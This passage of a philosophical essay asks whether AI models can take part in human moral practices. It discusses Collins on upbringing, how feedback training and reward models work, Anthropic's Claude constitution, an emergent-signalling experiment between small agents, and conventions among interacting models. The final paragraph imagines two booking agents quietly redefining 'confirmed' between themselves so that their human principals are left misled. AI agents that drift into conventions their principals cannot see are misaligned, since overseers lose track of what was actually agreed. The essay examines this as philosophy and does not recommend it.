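The choir members' acceptance of the robot cannot by itself settle whether it is a participant, because people accept things easily. Wittgenstein noted that we say even of dolls that they think. Fenoglio describes users who grow attached to chatbots and believe the chatbots care about them, and he thinks these users are mistaken. A child may lay a place for her doll at tea, but she does not expect it to remember what she said last week. The choir members do expect such things of the alto, and she can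 disappoint them. If they came to rely on the robot's word, blamed it when it failed them and listened when it blamed them, their acceptance would mean much more than if they only saved it a seat.

### Whether feedback training is an upbringing

The alto's parents treated her as a participant from birth, before she could do anything to qualify as one. They answered her cries as if they were requests and her babbling as if it were talk. Collins thinks that language models lack this kind of beginning, and that its absence matters most for morality.

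Collins divides socialisation, the process of learning to live in a society, into three stages. In the family, children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts. At school they learn to write and pick up some technical ideas. At university or work they learn specialist skills. A language model misses the first stage, starts partway through the second, and learns from the internet instead of from people. He speculates that children get their idea of truth from hearing the same things called by the same names every day. If a girl's parents called her rattle a rattle on Monday, a dog on Tuesday and a father on Wednesday, she might never learn that there was a right answer.

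Collins argues that consciousness would not solve this problem. He imagines a newborn who can read and has the whole internet but no family. She is conscious, but he thinks she would form no stable picture of the world, because she would meet every possible opinion with no guidance about which to trust. Families succeed partly because they restrict what a child hears, and small groups of scientists do the same.

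The point about names is a weak objection to models, because people who write about rattles nearly always call them rattles. It is more plausible for values, since the most active writers on the internet often hold views that most people reject. But developers can choose what text a model trains on, and in what order. Researchers could test Collins's view by training one model on ordinary family conversation first and everything else later, and another on the same text in random order. If Collins is right, the first model should make better moral judgements.

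What happens instead, according to Collins, is that developers act as "surrogate parents" and add some of the first stage afterwards. They show a rater two answers to the same question, and she picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts such choices. In the usual formula, the probability that she prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

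The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 points more than B. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. For an early version of ChatGPT, OpenAI also had workers in Kenya label toxic text so that the system could learn to avoid it.

Feedback training resembles one part of an upbringing. Wittgenstein thought that a child's first lessons in language must be training rather than explanation, because she does not yet have the words to understand an explanation. The German word he used, *Abrichtung*, usually refers to training animals. So the fact that feedback training is mechanical does not show that it could never lead to understanding. But in Wittgenstein's account, a child already cries when she hurts herself, and adults teach her exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying, whereas a model learns the sentences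 without ever having cried.

In *The Language Animal* (2016), Taylor draws on research into how infants share attention with the adults who look after them. Around her first birthday, a girl points at a dog and looks back at her father to see whether he is looking too. She may just want to enjoy the dog with him. When he says "dog", he names something they are already attending to together, and Taylor thinks children begin to learn language through such moments and the affection that goes with them. A rater and a model have no comparable moment, because the rater reads two answers on a screen and chooses one, and only a number derived from her choice reaches the model.

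Conversation with users comes somewhat closer. The alto and the chatbot can work through a difficult passage together. The chatbot can ask which bar she means, and she can ask why it suggests breathing there. This has some of the structure of shared attention, though she has no reason to think the chatbot enjoys the passage. The chatbot has also learned the language before they talk, whereas Taylor argues that shared attention comes before language.

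Developers can also give a model reasons, as parents do once a child can talk. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly for Claude to read, sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with large contributions from Joe Carlsmith, and several Claude models also contributed. Anthropic says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. It also hopes that developers can help powerful models to "embody the best in humanity". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the document a sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation and why the company shapes it as it does.

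This is the developer's own account of its product. It treats Claude as an heir to human culture, which fits the community version of the participation claim, since people have already lived the lives from which the concepts come. Anthropic can expect Claude to use human concepts even if Fenoglio is right that Claude has no standing among the people who use it. Claude models contributed to the text, which is a small step towards correcting others, but Anthropic decides what goes into the final version.

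A writer in Lawfare questions which community Claude would belong to. Virtue ethics traditionally assumes a community with shared practices and a shared idea of the good life, but Claude's users live all over the world and disagree about both. A child learns what modesty is from a particular family, and can later rebel against it. A model that has to suit everyone learns what many different families think about modesty, so it may be like the chatbot that can report what most people find shameful.

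Collins proposes bringing up a machine in an ordinary family, as psychologists once tried with chimpanzees. He said in 2024 that the machine would need to understand speech and recognise objects, and models have since become much better at both. He does not promise that it would work, but finds it hard to see how else a machine could acquire a human moral sense. Such an upbringing would also change the family, because the parents would have to treat the robot's first mistakes as a child's. It isn't obvious that they could do this for years with something they could switch off.

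### What machines learn from each other

Machines could also take part in practices of their own. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small programs that started with no language to see whether signals about the sender itself would emerge. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the programs were conscious.

Each program, or agent, received a secret number from 0 to 2 and a second number called its context. At each of ten steps, it had to choose one action that depended on its own secret number and one that depended on its partner's. For the partner's number, the right action was the remainder after adding that number, the agent's own context and the step number, then dividing by 3. For example, if the partner's number was 2, the context 4 and the step 3, the sum was 9, so the right action was 0. The agents could not see each other's numbers, but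 at each step they could send one of six signals or stay silent. The researchers rewarded the pair for correct actions but did not assign meanings to the signals.

With signals, the agents chose the right action for the partner's number 91% of the time, compared with 33% without them. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs, and no two pairs settled on the same code. When the researchers matched agents from different pairs, the signals didn't help on average and made performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations, because one agent's signal for 0 might be another's signal for 2.

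The researchers also let each agent see the signal it had just sent, and sometimes replaced that signal with a random one. Speaking carried a small penalty, so agents were often silent. After a replacement, they became more likely to speak at the next step, by 36 percentage points if it happened at step 1, 16 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. By then the partner usually knew the number already, so repeating it was hardly worth the penalty. After a replacement at step 2, the agent's new signal improved the partner's accuracy by about 8 points compared with an unrelated one. Agents that saw a signal from a different game instead of their own learned to ignore it.

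These agents do more than the dog with the sugar, because each compares the signal it sent with the one it meant to send. But this only helps them correct garbled signals. Neither agent ever tells the other that it has used a signal wrongly, which is the kind of correction Winch had in mind. The agents also stopped learning when training ended, so two that hadn't trained together could play forever without finding a common code, whereas two people without a common language would soon start pointing at things.

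More practice at this game would not teach the agents what a promise is, either. Both receive the same reward for the task, so neither gains by misleading the other, and they have no use for promises. Suppose researchers gave agents conflicting interests, let them remember who had misled them, and let them choose their partners. A signal might emerge that committed its sender to a later action, because agents that ignored their commitments would soon have no partners. Davidson's interpreter might reasonably translate it as "I promise". But if nothing in these agents' dealings corresponded to resentment, forgiveness or a good excuse, their concept would only resemble ours, much as settling differences in Taylor's village only resembles bargaining.

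Agents built from language models start much closer to people, because they already have our words. Fenoglio cites a study in which Ashery and colleagues observed conventions emerging among interacting models. He accepts that it is easy to read this as machines forming their own norms.

But Fenoglio denies that such conventions can be norms unless people take them up at some stage. This seems too strong. The rules of an isolated village are norms for the villagers even if no outsider ever hears of them. Fenoglio can reply that villagers challenge and punish each other, while models only settle into stable patterns. But that reply makes norms depend on how members treat each other, and he would need a further argument that only human beings can treat each other in that way.

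Such agents could also develop practices that lead them away from human concepts while they keep using the human words. If the choir's agent and the hall's agent deal with each other every week, after some months they may both take "confirmed" to mean that either side can still withdraw until the day before. Neither misleads the other, and their bookings go more smoothly than before. But the choir and the hall's owner still use the word in its old sense, and they discover the change only when another choir is already using the hall.
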